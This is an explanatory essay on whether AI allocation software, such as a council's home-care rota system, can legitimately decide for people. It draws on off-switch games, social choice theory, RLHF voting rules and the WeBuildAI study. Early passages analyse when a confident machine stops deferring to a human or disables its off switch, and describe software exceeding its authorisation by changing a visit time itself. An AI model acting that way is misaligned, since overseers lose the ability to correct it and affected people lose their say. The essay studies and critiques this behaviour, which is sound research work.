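Suppose the software does not know what Ana uses two of her hours for. With probability 0.7 they are worth 2 points to her, and moving to (2, 4, 4) gains 4 points overall, as before. With probability 0.3 they keep her out of hospital and are worth 12 points, so the move loses 6. A care manager knows which is true and approves the move only if the total would rise. The expected results are:

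- Act at once: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1.0
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask the manager: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8

Asking is worth 1.8 points more than acting, because the manager prevents a loss of 6 points in three cases out of ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person judges correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

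The advantage of asking shrinks as the software learns. If the software becomes certain that the move gains 4 points, it earns 4 whether it acts or asks. Suppose the manager also makes mistakes, giving the wrong answer with probability e whichever case is true. At the original odds, asking then yields 2.8 − 4.6e, which beats acting at once as long as e is below about 0.39. But if the software learns enough to put the probability of a gain at 0.98, acting yields 3.80, while asking a manager who is right 95 per cent of the time yields about 3.72, so the software does better by acting without asking.

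For cases where the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the incentive to wait as a formula:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] is how sharply, on average, the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The second part is the machine's expected loss if the answers were random. When a confident machine faces an erratic person, the first part is small and the second may be large, so the machine does not wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, and give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

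A designer might try to keep a system deferring to a person by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, this makes the system less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose between. The argument also assumes that the person's answer is the only source of information. If there are other sources, the system may do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide.

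The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows which of two operating systems she is running, and only the machine knows which one its code suits. If the machine always waits for her approval, they average 1 point. They average 1.75 if it asks only about code for the newer system, because that code could crash her computer, and runs the other code without asking. So always deferring may not be best, even when the person is perfectly rational.

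Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other does, that side can make the decision alone with no loss. Suppose the council put sensors in Ana's flat that recorded when she got up, ate and fell, until the software knew everything about her care that the manager did. In the game, there would no longer be any reason to ask the manager, even though nobody had authorised the software to decide. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, is not a reliable remedy, because in some cases they found that it made the machine defer less often.

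In these games, the machine defers to people to get information, and it stops when the expected loss from deferring outweighs the value of that information. But someone with the right to decide is entitled to have their answer count even when everybody can predict it. A machine can also predict accurately what people want and still exceed what they have authorised. Suppose the council has authorised the software only to draft proposals. If the software correctly predicts that Ana would like a later morning visit and changes the time itself, it has exceeded its authorisation, even if she is pleased.

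### Whose utility does the system learn?

The care manager in the example judged by the total for all three residents. Suppose the software instead asks Ana, who would refuse in both cases because she loses 2 points in one and 12 in the other. Her refusal is then no evidence of which case is true, so the probability of a gain stays at 0.7, moving the hours still has an expected value of 1.0, and the software moves them. If she would have accepted the 2-point loss out of concern for Ben, her refusal would show that the hours are vital, and the software would leave them alone. In this game, a refusal protects Ana only to the extent that it is evidence about the total, so a resident who always refuses gets no protection.

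This happens because the designer chose the total as the utility to learn. If the designer had chosen Ana's own utility, counting only her hours, the software would try to give her all ten. If the designer had chosen the council's priorities, Ana would be one source of evidence about them, and perhaps not a very good one. More data does not help with this choice. Even if the software established beyond doubt that Ana wants four hours and the council wants her to have two, that would not show who is entitled to settle the disagreement.

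Assistance games avoid the question by assuming one human with one utility. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) points out that the original off-switch game and an early reformulation both assume a single utility, which leaves no room for values that cannot be compared. Ana's attachment to Marta may be such a value. Systems trained on feedback from many people do learn from people who disagree with one another. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the learned objective is then a collective decision, made through an aggregation rule that the training method implies and that perhaps nobody chose deliberately.

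Singh describes the same gap in terms of consent. In his example, an assistant posts pictures for its user, Alice. Even if it has learned what Alice wants and has her permission, it also needs consent from the friends who appear in the pictures. Serving one person well does not settle how the system should treat the other people it affects. If the software is the council's assistant, Ana is in the position of Alice's friends.

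A designer can build in deference that does not depend on what the system knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game and relates one of its requirements to an emergency stop, whose value does not depend on the task. The council could give Ana's refusal the same status, so that the software would gain nothing by working out whether she was right. This would be close to the rule of absolute priority discussed earlier, with the same difficulties when several people refuse at once. The designer would also have to supply this rule, because the software could not learn it by observing Ana's preferences, however closely.

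### Learning norms instead of preferences

Some researchers think that learning preferences is itself a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot whose reward depends only on carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows the contract has implied terms. If she broke it, a court might make her pay, other employers might hear about it, and she would feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building machines that predict what a community would condemn and count that predicted condemnation against an action.

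"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that learning norms is different from learning preferences. A preference belongs to an individual, while a norm is a lasting pattern in how a group behaves and what it punishes. Norms also depend on context. A worker told to carry boxes across a room would normally avoid knocking over a vase in her path, even if nobody mentioned it. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, she should probably ignore the vase, unless it is sacred to the people she is trying to help.

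This is an improvement for an allocation system. Even without a written rule, a carer knows that she should not rearrange a client's visits while the client is in hospital and cannot object. Software that had learned this norm would wait. Some norms also concern who decides. If the local norm is that nobody cuts a person's care without asking her, software that has learned it correctly has to ask Ana rather than predict her answer.

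But software that learns what a community condemns is learning something nearer to descriptive than to normative legitimacy. Suppose the council's records show that officials cut hours without asking in nine cases out of ten, and that hardly anyone complained. The software would predict little condemnation and keep cutting hours without asking. Residents may have thought the practice was fair, or they may have been afraid of losing more. The proposal also treats condemnation as a penalty to be weighed against gains, so a large enough gain would outweigh it.

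*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption that preferences adequately represent what people value. Preferences leave out the reasons behind a choice, and a single utility scale may force comparisons between values that have no common measure. The paper proposes aligning a system with standards appropriate to its social role, much as people assess doctors and judges by the standards of the job and not by whether each patient or litigant got what they wanted. It argues that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

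On this view, the council's software would have a role something like that of a rationing officer, who must keep accurate records, treat like cases alike and stay within the powers the council granted. This fits authorisation much better than an assistance game does, since a role comes with limits. Whether the standards have authority over Ana and the other residents then depends on how they are negotiated. They may have some if the residents really take part, but the same does not follow if a program works out what the residents would have agreed to.

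### Agreements that nobody made

Real negotiation is too slow for a council that makes hundreds of decisions a week. Rawls proposed finding fair principles without it, by asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing their place in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, tested this idea in five studies with 2,508 people. Participants joined a group gathering wood, in which some players had many trees on their land and others had few. They chose whether an AI assistant should raise the group's total harvest or help those with the least. Participants who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew it, and were more likely to stand by their choice once they learned their position.

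That is useful evidence about which principles people find fair when self-interest is removed, but it doesn't settle how the council should divide ten hours. At the point values used so far, an hour is worth 1 point to Ana and 3 to Ben or Cara. Helping the worst-off as much as possible leads to (6, 2, 2), which takes an hour each from Ben and Cara and gives everyone 6 points. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being each person should instead choose the highest average. With the two-hour floor, that leads to (2, 4, 4), which takes two hours from Ana. A designer chooses between these imagined agreements by deciding how cautious the imagined parties are.

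*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), proposes a practical way to apply this idea to machines. An AI system should aim at the agreements that the people affected would reach under the right conditions. Working those out takes a lot of effort, so the system should approximate them with shortcuts that trade effort against accuracy. In the council's case, an existing rule might be enough for moving a visit from Tuesday to Wednesday, while halving someone's care could justify a detailed simulation of what Ana, Ben and Cara would say to each other, or an actual meeting between them.

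Ronald Dworkin's essay on Rawls, *The Original Position* (1973), raised the classic objection to all such methods, that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all." Suppose you would have sold a painting for 100 dollars on Monday because you did not know what it was worth, but nobody made you an offer. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. No court should make you sell it for 100 dollars on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday.

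Predicting that residents would consent is not the same as obtaining their consent, however accurate the simulation. Suppose a council needs residents' consent to cut their awards, and its software predicts that 200 of them would each agree to give up an hour. If the software is right about 190, the council still has consent from none of them, and the same would be true if it were right about all 200. If the council acts on the predictions, the ten residents who would have refused also have to find out what happened and complain.

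Dworkin thought imagined agreements had some value, because the fact that people would accept certain terms can help show that the terms are fair. The reason to favour the terms is then their fairness, not the agreement. Resource-rational contractualism is more convincing when read this way. A council could use it to draft proposals that residents are likely to find reasonable, drop those that nobody in Ana's position would accept, and decide which cases deserve a meeting.

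Sometimes a prediction has to stand in for a person's answer. When Ana arrives at hospital unconscious, doctors may treat her as they think she would want, because she cannot speak and waiting would harm her. That permission ends when she wakes up and can answer for herself. The council is rarely in that position when it considers changing her weekly visits, because it can usually telephone her.

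## Can a collective ranking respect each person's right to decide?

The residents the council telephones will often disagree, and somebody has to turn their answers into one decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to do this. It usually starts from each person's ranking of the options and looks for a rule that combines the rankings into one collective ranking, or at least picks a winner.

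The choice of rule can matter as much as the rankings. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. Suppose the voters are residents and the options are three home-care rotas:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
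| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives a rota 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant run-off voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Simple majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs method ignores the narrowest of these majorities, so B wins. The same ballots therefore produce a different winner under each of these three well-known rules.

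In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has some such weakness. He wanted a rule that accepts any set of individual rankings and always produces a complete collective ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking should put A above B, which economists call the Pareto condition. The order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that with at least three options and a finite number of voters (two or more), the only rule that meets all these demands is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Most practical rules, including the Borda count, give up the last demand.

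Arrow's theorem largely does not apply to the council's software, because the software adds up points rather than using rankings alone, and so compares what Ana loses with what Ben gains. Amartya Sen argued in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), that allowing such comparisons makes reasonable collective decisions possible. But they do not help with his own theorem about liberty because, as he pointed out, a person's claim to settle a private matter does not depend on her caring about it more than other people do.

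### One copy of a book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. If you want pink walls at home, you should be able to have them even if most of your neighbours would like them white. His best-known example concerns two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three possible allocations:

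- N: nobody reads the book.
- P: Prude reads it.
- L: Lewd reads it.

Prude ranks them N, P, L. He would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted by it. Lewd ranks them P, L, N. He would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy the thought of Prude reading it even more.

N and P differ only in whether Prude reads, which is his own business. He prefers N, so the collective ranking should put N above P. L and N differ only in whether Lewd reads. He prefers L, so L should go above N. Both men prefer P to L, so the Pareto condition puts P above L. This makes a cycle, with P above L, L above N and N above P. Whichever allocation a library chose, it would either override one man's choice about his own reading or pick an allocation that both men like less than another available one.

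The theorem shows that no rule can accept every possible set of preferences, satisfy the Pareto condition and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. The proof does not need Arrow's independence condition, or even a complete collective ranking, so relaxing those requirements does not avoid the result.

Scoring the options does not help either. Suppose each man gets 3 points for his first choice, 2 for his second and 1 for his third. P scores 5, N scores 4 and L scores 3, so software that maximised the sum would give the book to Prude, who does not want to read it. Different points could make N win, but no objective that rises when both men are better off can choose L, because P is better for both. Such an objective must either give the book to Prude against his wishes or leave it unread when Lewd wants to read it.

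### Rights that come before the ranking

Nozick responded by taking rights out of the ranking. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Mezzetti, that the exercise of rights "fixes some features of the world". A collective ranking can then be used to choose among any options that remain. Once Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, there are none. In the same way, Ana could decide who washes her and when she gets up, and the software could then look for the best rota that fits those decisions. Rights are constraints under this approach, so the two men may end up with L although both prefer P.

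Arrow noted that Nozick rejected the widespread doctrine that a just distribution is the outcome of a social decision. He granted that the difficulty of designing a coherent way to make such decisions might give Nozick's view some support, but was not persuaded.

Nozick's account also assumes that everyone can exercise their rights at the same time. Everyone can choose the colour of their own walls, and Ana, Ben and Cara can each turn away a carer they dislike, but they cannot each have a right to four hours when the council has only ten. If Prude and Lewd both wanted to read the only copy tonight, someone would first have to decide who was entitled to it. Nozick's scheme can therefore apply to a scarce good only after someone has shared out the rights to it.

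Allan Gibbard suggested a different solution in 1974, letting people waive their rights. If Prude insists on N over P, Lewd's right then puts L over N, and Prude gets the allocation he likes least. Prude does better to waive his right to leave the book unread, because nothing then ranks above P and he reads the book. Lewd has no similar reason to waive his right, because insisting on it does not lead to anything he likes less than N.

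This removes the cycle, but Gibbard's rule uses the rankings to determine when a right lapses, so it only predicts Prude's consent. A family that gives up a priority in school admissions, by contrast, actually agrees to do so. Prude might refuse to waive his right even though he would gain, because he may think that reading the book is wrong and that he should not do wrong to keep Lewd from reading it.

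### Rights as permitted actions

Gibbard also showed that rights of Sen's kind can contradict one another even without the Pareto condition. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose Tuesday or Thursday at a day centre. Ana wants to go on the same day as Ben, and Ben wants to avoid her. If both go on Tuesday, Ben would rather go on Thursday, so his right over his own day rules that outcome out. If Ana goes on Tuesday and Ben on Thursday, Ana would rather go on Thursday too, so her right rules that out. The same reasoning eliminates the other two combinations, so no outcome is left, even though Ana and Ben can each still pick a day.

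This kind of difficulty led several economists and philosophers to describe rights without mentioning preferences. Hammond (1996) credits Robert Sugden and Peter Gärdenfors in particular with the move to game forms. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the result of every combination of actions. On this account, Ana's right is the freedom to choose either day, whatever she prefers and whatever the result.

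Suppose she picks Tuesday, expecting to see Ben, but he picks Thursday. She would have preferred an outcome that differs only in her own day, so Sen's condition treats her right as violated. But she used her right and guessed wrong about his day. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) use a different counterexample to argue that Sen's concept often conflicts with our intuitive view of rights and misses important kinds of rights. They propose the game form as a better description of rights.

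A game form is also a natural way to write down a decision right for software, because it states who may do what and leaves the outcome to them. But its designer's choices can determine who gets what. Suppose the library offers its one copy to Prude first, and then to Lewd if Prude declines. Prude takes it, because he knows Lewd would otherwise take it and he prefers P to L. If the library offers it to Lewd first, Lewd takes it, because he knows that Prude would decline and nobody would then read it. Both men are free to accept or refuse in either case, but the order in which the library makes the offers determines which of them reads the book.

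The example also shows that game forms do not remove the original conflict. When Lewd gets the first offer, the result is L, and both men would prefer P. They could make a deal in which Lewd declines and Prude promises to read the book. But Lewd would need a way to check that Prude was reading it, and most people would not want a library to enforce the deal.

Sen accepts that his original formulation was incomplete. He distinguishes the process aspect of liberty, being in charge of a choice, from its opportunity aspect, being able to get what one would choose. He thinks a theory that considers only process is as narrow as one that considers only results. Suppose the council asks Ana whether she will accept a male carer, but managers finalise the rota before they read her answer. She is free to tick either box, but when she ticks "no", a man still comes to wash her. One could reply that the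 council designed the game form badly, which seems right, but the design is bad because Ana does not get what she chose.

In a 1992 reply, Sen also challenged the defenders of game forms to explain how a society decides which actions to permit. His own solution to the paradox is to accept that liberty and unanimous preference limit each other, and to ask people how they would balance the two. Lewd may want Prude to read the book but also think that this wish should carry no weight, because Prude's reading is Prude's affair. If the library therefore ignores the wish, P no longer has unanimous support over L, and the cycle disappears. If Lewd isn't willing to discount his own preference, the library has to decide how much it should count.

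### Giving everyone a veto

The Pareto condition is about what everyone prefers. A unanimity rule requires more, because a change goes ahead only if everyone actually votes for it. Unanimity is the voting rule closest to consent, but it differs from consent because it lets people block changes that don't concern them. For example, Ben could stop the council from moving Ana's visit from Tuesday to Wednesday, even though the visit has nothing to do with him on either day.

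In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the classic economic analysis of voting rules, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh two burdens that a person faces when a group makes decisions. The first is the harm that other people's decisions may do her, which falls as the group requires more votes and reaches zero at unanimity, when she can block any decision. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of votes required and climbs steeply near unanimity. The best voting rule minimises the total, so a group may want unanimity for decisions that could ruin someone and a simple majority for routine ones.

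Much of the difficulty of reaching agreement comes from holdouts. In the move to (2, 4, 4), Ana loses 2 points and Ben and Cara gain 6 between them. If they could do her favours in return, any total worth between 2 and 6 points would leave all three better off, and Ana could hold out for nearly 6. Now suppose that one of the two hours comes from Ana and the other from her neighbour Dora, that each would lose only 1 point, and that each has a veto. If each asks for favours worth 4 points, the total of 8 exceeds the 6 points that Ben and Cara gain, so the move fails although all four could have benefited.

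The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that unanimity favours whatever already exists. Moving from (4, 3, 3) to (2, 4, 4) requires all three residents to agree, so any one of them can block it. If Ben and Cara have too few hours, Ana alone can keep it that way, even though nobody ever asked them to agree to (4, 3, 3).

Rae had also calculated which rule gives a person the best chance of getting her way when she is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it. With three people voting independently, the chance is 75 per cent under majority rule and 62.5 per cent under unanimity. The calculation treats every defeat as equally bad, which is reasonable for a long series of minor decisions but not when the proposal is to halve Ana's care and give the hours she loses to the other two voters.

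Rae's objection is strongest when the existing allocation is an accident, such as when Ana has four hours only because she applied before the others. Her veto then protects her place in the queue. The objection is weaker if she holds an award of four hours until spring, because her veto then protects something the council has already promised her.

### Agreeing to a rule

Vetoes are especially harmful when care is scarce. All ten hours are in use, so giving one resident an extra hour means taking an hour from another. Someone who becomes eligible tomorrow will get no care until somebody agrees to give some up, so a council that needed consent for each allocation would mostly protect whoever arrived first.

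Buchanan and Tullock proposed seeking unanimity on the rules, then deciding particular cases under those rules by an easier method. People agree more easily on a rule than on a particular case because they do not yet know whether they will gain or lose from the rule.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara consider a rule that when one of them comes home from hospital, the other two each give up an hour until that person recovers. For this example, let an hour be worth 5 points to someone who is recovering and 2 points to anyone else. The person coming home gains 10 points and the others lose 2 each. If exactly one of them will go into hospital this year, and each is equally likely to be the one, the rule is worth this much to each of them:

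(1/3 × 10) − (2/3 × 2) = 2

All three have a reason to agree to the rule. When Ben comes home in March, Ana and Cara will each lose 2 points, and both might refuse if the council asked them again. But their earlier agreement to the rule can entitle the council to move the hours without asking.

The result depends on residents not knowing too much about their own health risks. If Cara learns that her chance of going into hospital is only 1 in 10, she loses 0.8 points on average under the rule and has a selfish reason to vote against it. She would break even at 1 in 6. Software that gave each resident an accurate forecast of their health could therefore make it harder for them to agree on a rule.

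The residents actually make this agreement, unlike the one Rawls imagines behind a veil of ignorance, so it binds only those who made it. Dev could accept the rule when he applies for care, but his acceptance means little if he has nowhere else to go. Rae's objection applies here too, because if changing the rules requires unanimity, one person can keep an old rule in force after everyone else has come to regret it.

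*Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1996) offers a formal way to study such agreements. In its framework, people rank pairs, each made up of an outcome and the procedure that produced it. Ana might prefer two hours under a rule she helped to make over three hours at a manager's discretion. An ordinary ranking of allocations would not show this preference. But the residents may also disagree about these pairs, and combining their rankings requires another rule.

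### Voting rules inside AI training

Companies that train language models also have to combine many people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters say which of two answers they prefer. The company uses these preferences to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

Halpern and colleagues, who treat this training as a collective decision, also identify the voting rule it implies. The standard method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer y to answer z depends on the difference between their scores:

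Pr(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Here r(y) and r(z) are the scores that the reward model has to learn. With unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores it could assign, the model would rank answers by their Borda count. With the 23 residents' ballots, it would put rota C on top, although 13 residents prefer B to C. The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable, which is good for compromise but can reward blandness. Many developers first replace the raters' individual judgements with the majority view on each pair. The method then ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. Each rota wins one, so all three tie.

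Under the Borda count, adding a near-copy of an option can also change the winner. Suppose somebody adds rota B2, a lightly reworded copy of B, and every resident ranks it just below B. With four options, a first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1. B now scores 47, C 35, A 32 and B2 24. B has overtaken C, although no resident has changed their mind. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this can happen in training without anyone intending it. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but a designer has to decide what counts as similar. If a council let software draft the options for a residents' vote, the software could likewise change the winner by adding drafts.

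A real reward model also cannot score each answer independently, because it calculates scores from features that answers share, so raising one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can violate even the Pareto condition. In some cases, every rater prefers one answer to another, but the model that best fits all the comparisons gives the other answer a higher score. The proof shows that such cases exist for simple reward models, but not how often they occur in practice.

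Some researchers would use a maximal lottery instead of looking for a single winner. It picks an option at random, using probabilities chosen so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. For the three rotas, the probabilities are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C, so C, the Borda winner, is the least likely to be picked. Halpern and colleagues explain that, as raters' choices become less random, the worst-case loss of welfare under this approach comes close to the smallest possible for any method using only anonymous comparisons. This result relies on the same assumption about how raters choose.

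Voters may also have reasons to misreport their views. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Her honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 would lower it to 4, which is closer to what she wants. Taking the median prevents this tactic from working, since the median is 6 either way. But every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people an incentive to vote insincerely.

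Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule deliberately. A panel could rank the answers to each question, and a stated rule could combine the rankings before they reach the reward model. One reason is that RLHF can give minority groups too little weight, a problem that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also discusses. That paper shows that, under certain assumptions, maximising social welfare becomes a fairly standard optimisation problem, and that developers can then build in other social objectives.

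Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses Sen's paradox to argue that no democratic form of RLHF can respect the private preferences of more than one person, so no model trained this way can suit everybody. He recommends that companies publish their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users.

Mishra's example does not support the argument. Two raters consider three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2) and that the matter is complicated (3). One ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra says that respecting their rights puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, but this gives the order 2, 3, 1, which has no cycle. Sen's theorem is still true, but it shows only that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict, which is much weaker than saying that every model must fail every user.

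The conflict also depends on everyone having to get the same answer. If each user can choose how their own assistant talks about the party, that becomes a personal choice, like the colour of their walls. Some users will still care what other people's assistants say, as Lewd cares what Prude reads. Allocation systems have less room for this solution, because if a council gives Ana an hour of a carer's time, Ben can't have the same hour.

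### Who may hold the vote

Axioms like these protect residents. Under an anonymous rule, swapping two people's ballots never changes the result, so Ana's vote counts as much as the council leader's. Under a rule that is independent of clones, nobody can win by adding copies of an option to the ballot. A rule that satisfies the Pareto condition never ranks a rota above one that everybody prefers. If a council published its rule and the ballots, anyone could check the count.

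But these are all properties of the function that turns ballots into a result, and Ben's brother could apply the same function without gaining any right to move anyone's hours.

The axioms also take the list of voters as given. Conitzer and colleagues discuss how to choose, from everyone an AI system affects, a smaller group to give feedback, such as by drawing a representative sample or letting people elect or appoint someone to speak for them. If Ana appoints a neighbour to answer for her, the neighbour has her permission, but a stranger chosen for a sample because their age and income match hers does not.

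Developers have often recruited raters through commercial labour platforms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on the pooled answers of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise society's preferences. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's raters in 2023 were from the Philippines and Bangladesh, and that the company favoured raters who agreed with its researchers. If the council's supplier used a panel like that to decide how many points an hour of care is worth, Ana would have no vote, even if the supplier counted every rater's vote equally and followed every unanimous judgement.

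## Does letting people shape the objective authorise the result?

A council could ask its residents what they want the software to aim for and build the objective from their answers, instead of relying on a supplier's raters. Researchers have tried versions of this with donated food, games played for money and shared chores. A council that did this might think it no longer needed residents' consent to each result. Whether it would be right depends on who chose the options residents were given, whether anyone could refuse, and whether the people who lost had accepted something that binds them.

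### Reporting a preference about the objective

Shirali and colleagues would ask people what the system should aim for as well as what each item is worth to them. The designer lists possible objectives, such as a person's own utility or the utility of the worst-off, and each person reports how much weight they would give each. This gives each person i a value v_i(x) that depends on the whole allocation x, not just on i's own share. The system then maximises the sum of these values instead of the sum of utilities.

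Their main case uses a model of inequality aversion by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

v_i = u_i − α_i B_i − β_i A_i

B_i measures how far person i is behind. The system adds up the amounts by which better-off people's utilities exceed i's and divides by n − 1, the number of other people. It calculates A_i, how far i is ahead, in the same way. Each person reports how much they mind being behind (α_i) and being ahead (β_i).

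Suppose the council has one extra block of care to divide between Ben and Cara, ignoring their existing hours. The whole block would give Ben 1 point of utility or Cara 0.8, and both report α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Maximising total utility gives Ben everything. Under the participatory rule, moving a small share s to Cara takes s points from Ben and gives her 0.8s, so total utility falls by 0.2s. But it also narrows the gap between them by 1.8s, and each point of gap lowers the rule's objective by 0.3 (0.1 because Ben dislikes being ahead and 0.2 because Cara dislikes being behind). Narrowing the gap therefore adds 0.54s, which is more than the 0.2s lost, so the system keeps moving care until the gap closes. Ben gets 44 per cent of the block and Cara 56 per cent.

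| | Standard rule | Participatory rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's utility | 1 | 0.444 |
| Cara's utility | 0 | 0.444 |
| Total utility | 1 | 0.889 |
| Ben's reported value | 0.9 | 0.444 |
| Cara's reported value | −0.2 | 0.444 |
| Total reported value | 0.7 | 0.889 |

Shirali and colleagues define the loss as the fall in total utility, here 0.111, and the gain as the rise in total reported value, here 0.189. The individual trade-off is the largest factor by which anyone's utility shrinks. For Ben, the factor is 1/0.444, or 2.25.

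They prove that when two people share several items, the loss is at most

c × (the total worth to person 1 of the items that person 1 values more), where c = 2(β_1 + α_2) / (1 + β_1 + α_2)

and person 1 is whoever does better under the standard rule. In the example c is 0.46, so the bound is about four times the actual loss. With more people, the loss as a share of total utility stays below a limit that depends on how much people dislike inequality and not on how many people there are. Imposing fairness as a constraint can be much more expensive. If a designer requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own, the proportion of utility lost can approach 100 per cent as the group grows.

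The gain in reported value can also be many times the loss in utility. If the block were worth 0.99 to Cara, the participatory rule would lower utility by 0.005 points and raise reported value by 0.295 points.

Individuals have much less protection. Shirali and colleagues show that in a group of n people, the individual trade-off can come close to n, even when people mind inequality only slightly and total utility hardly changes. In a group of 100, one person could end up with about 1 per cent of what the standard rule would have given them. This tends to happen when everyone wants the same things and the standard rule gives one person nearly everything, in which case the standard allocation may be the one that needs justifying.

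Still, Ben is worse off even by the measure he helped to write. His reported value falls from 0.9 to 0.444, and the total rises only because Cara gains more than he loses. His answer about being ahead also made little difference, because the system equalises their utilities whenever his β and Cara's α add up to more than 0.111. If he had reported a β of 0.01, the sum would have been 0.21 and he would have lost just as much. Such losses are normal in collective decisions, but they mean that Ben's participation cannot count as agreement.

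The designer still chose the set of objectives and the rule for adding up the answers. Ben could say how much he minds inequality, but he had no way to say that the council must not touch an award it has already made to him. Cara also has a reason to exaggerate. If she did not mind being behind at all, an honest answer would make the sum 0.1 and give Ben the whole block, whereas claiming an α of 0.2 would get her more than half of it. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to elicit honest answers and acknowledge that participants might abuse the process.

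### Twenty-three models vote on food donations

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations such as shelters and food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day, dispatchers each had to place more than 100 donations. They tended to choose organisations they had used recently, so 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted software to help, but its staff were unsure how much further a volunteer should drive to reach people in greater need.

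In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues put this question to the people involved. Over a year they worked with 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two possible recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in up to eight respects, including travel time, poverty rate and weeks since their last delivery. A program then fitted weights to each person's answers.

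Fifteen participants also wrote their own points table, compared it with the fitted model and chose which of the two should represent them. Ten chose the fitted model. One of the others preferred his own table, even though it matched his answers only 76 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for the fitted model, because he thought policy should come from principles and not from reactions to particular cases. The other eight participants in the study left before choosing, but their fitted models were still used to cast votes on their behalf.

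When a donation comes in, the 23 models rank the possible recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final decision. The models have unequal votes because all but one of the participants asked thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Since there were only three staff, each had about 15 per cent of the votes, compared with 3 per cent for each person from a recipient organisation.

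Lee and colleagues tested the result on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the human dispatchers to 42, compared with 32 if the software had picked recipients at random. The food also went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Because the test replayed old donations, it can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

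Participants said that taking part made them trust the software and the charity more, although one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave less weight to poverty and food access than she did. These findings concern descriptive legitimacy, and Lee and colleagues take their definition of legitimacy from Weber.

The clients who eat the food had no model of their own. The charity had no contact details for them, and most did not know where the food came from. Lee and colleagues therefore let the staff of the recipient organisations speak for them, although no client had appointed those staff. The researchers planned to include clients later.

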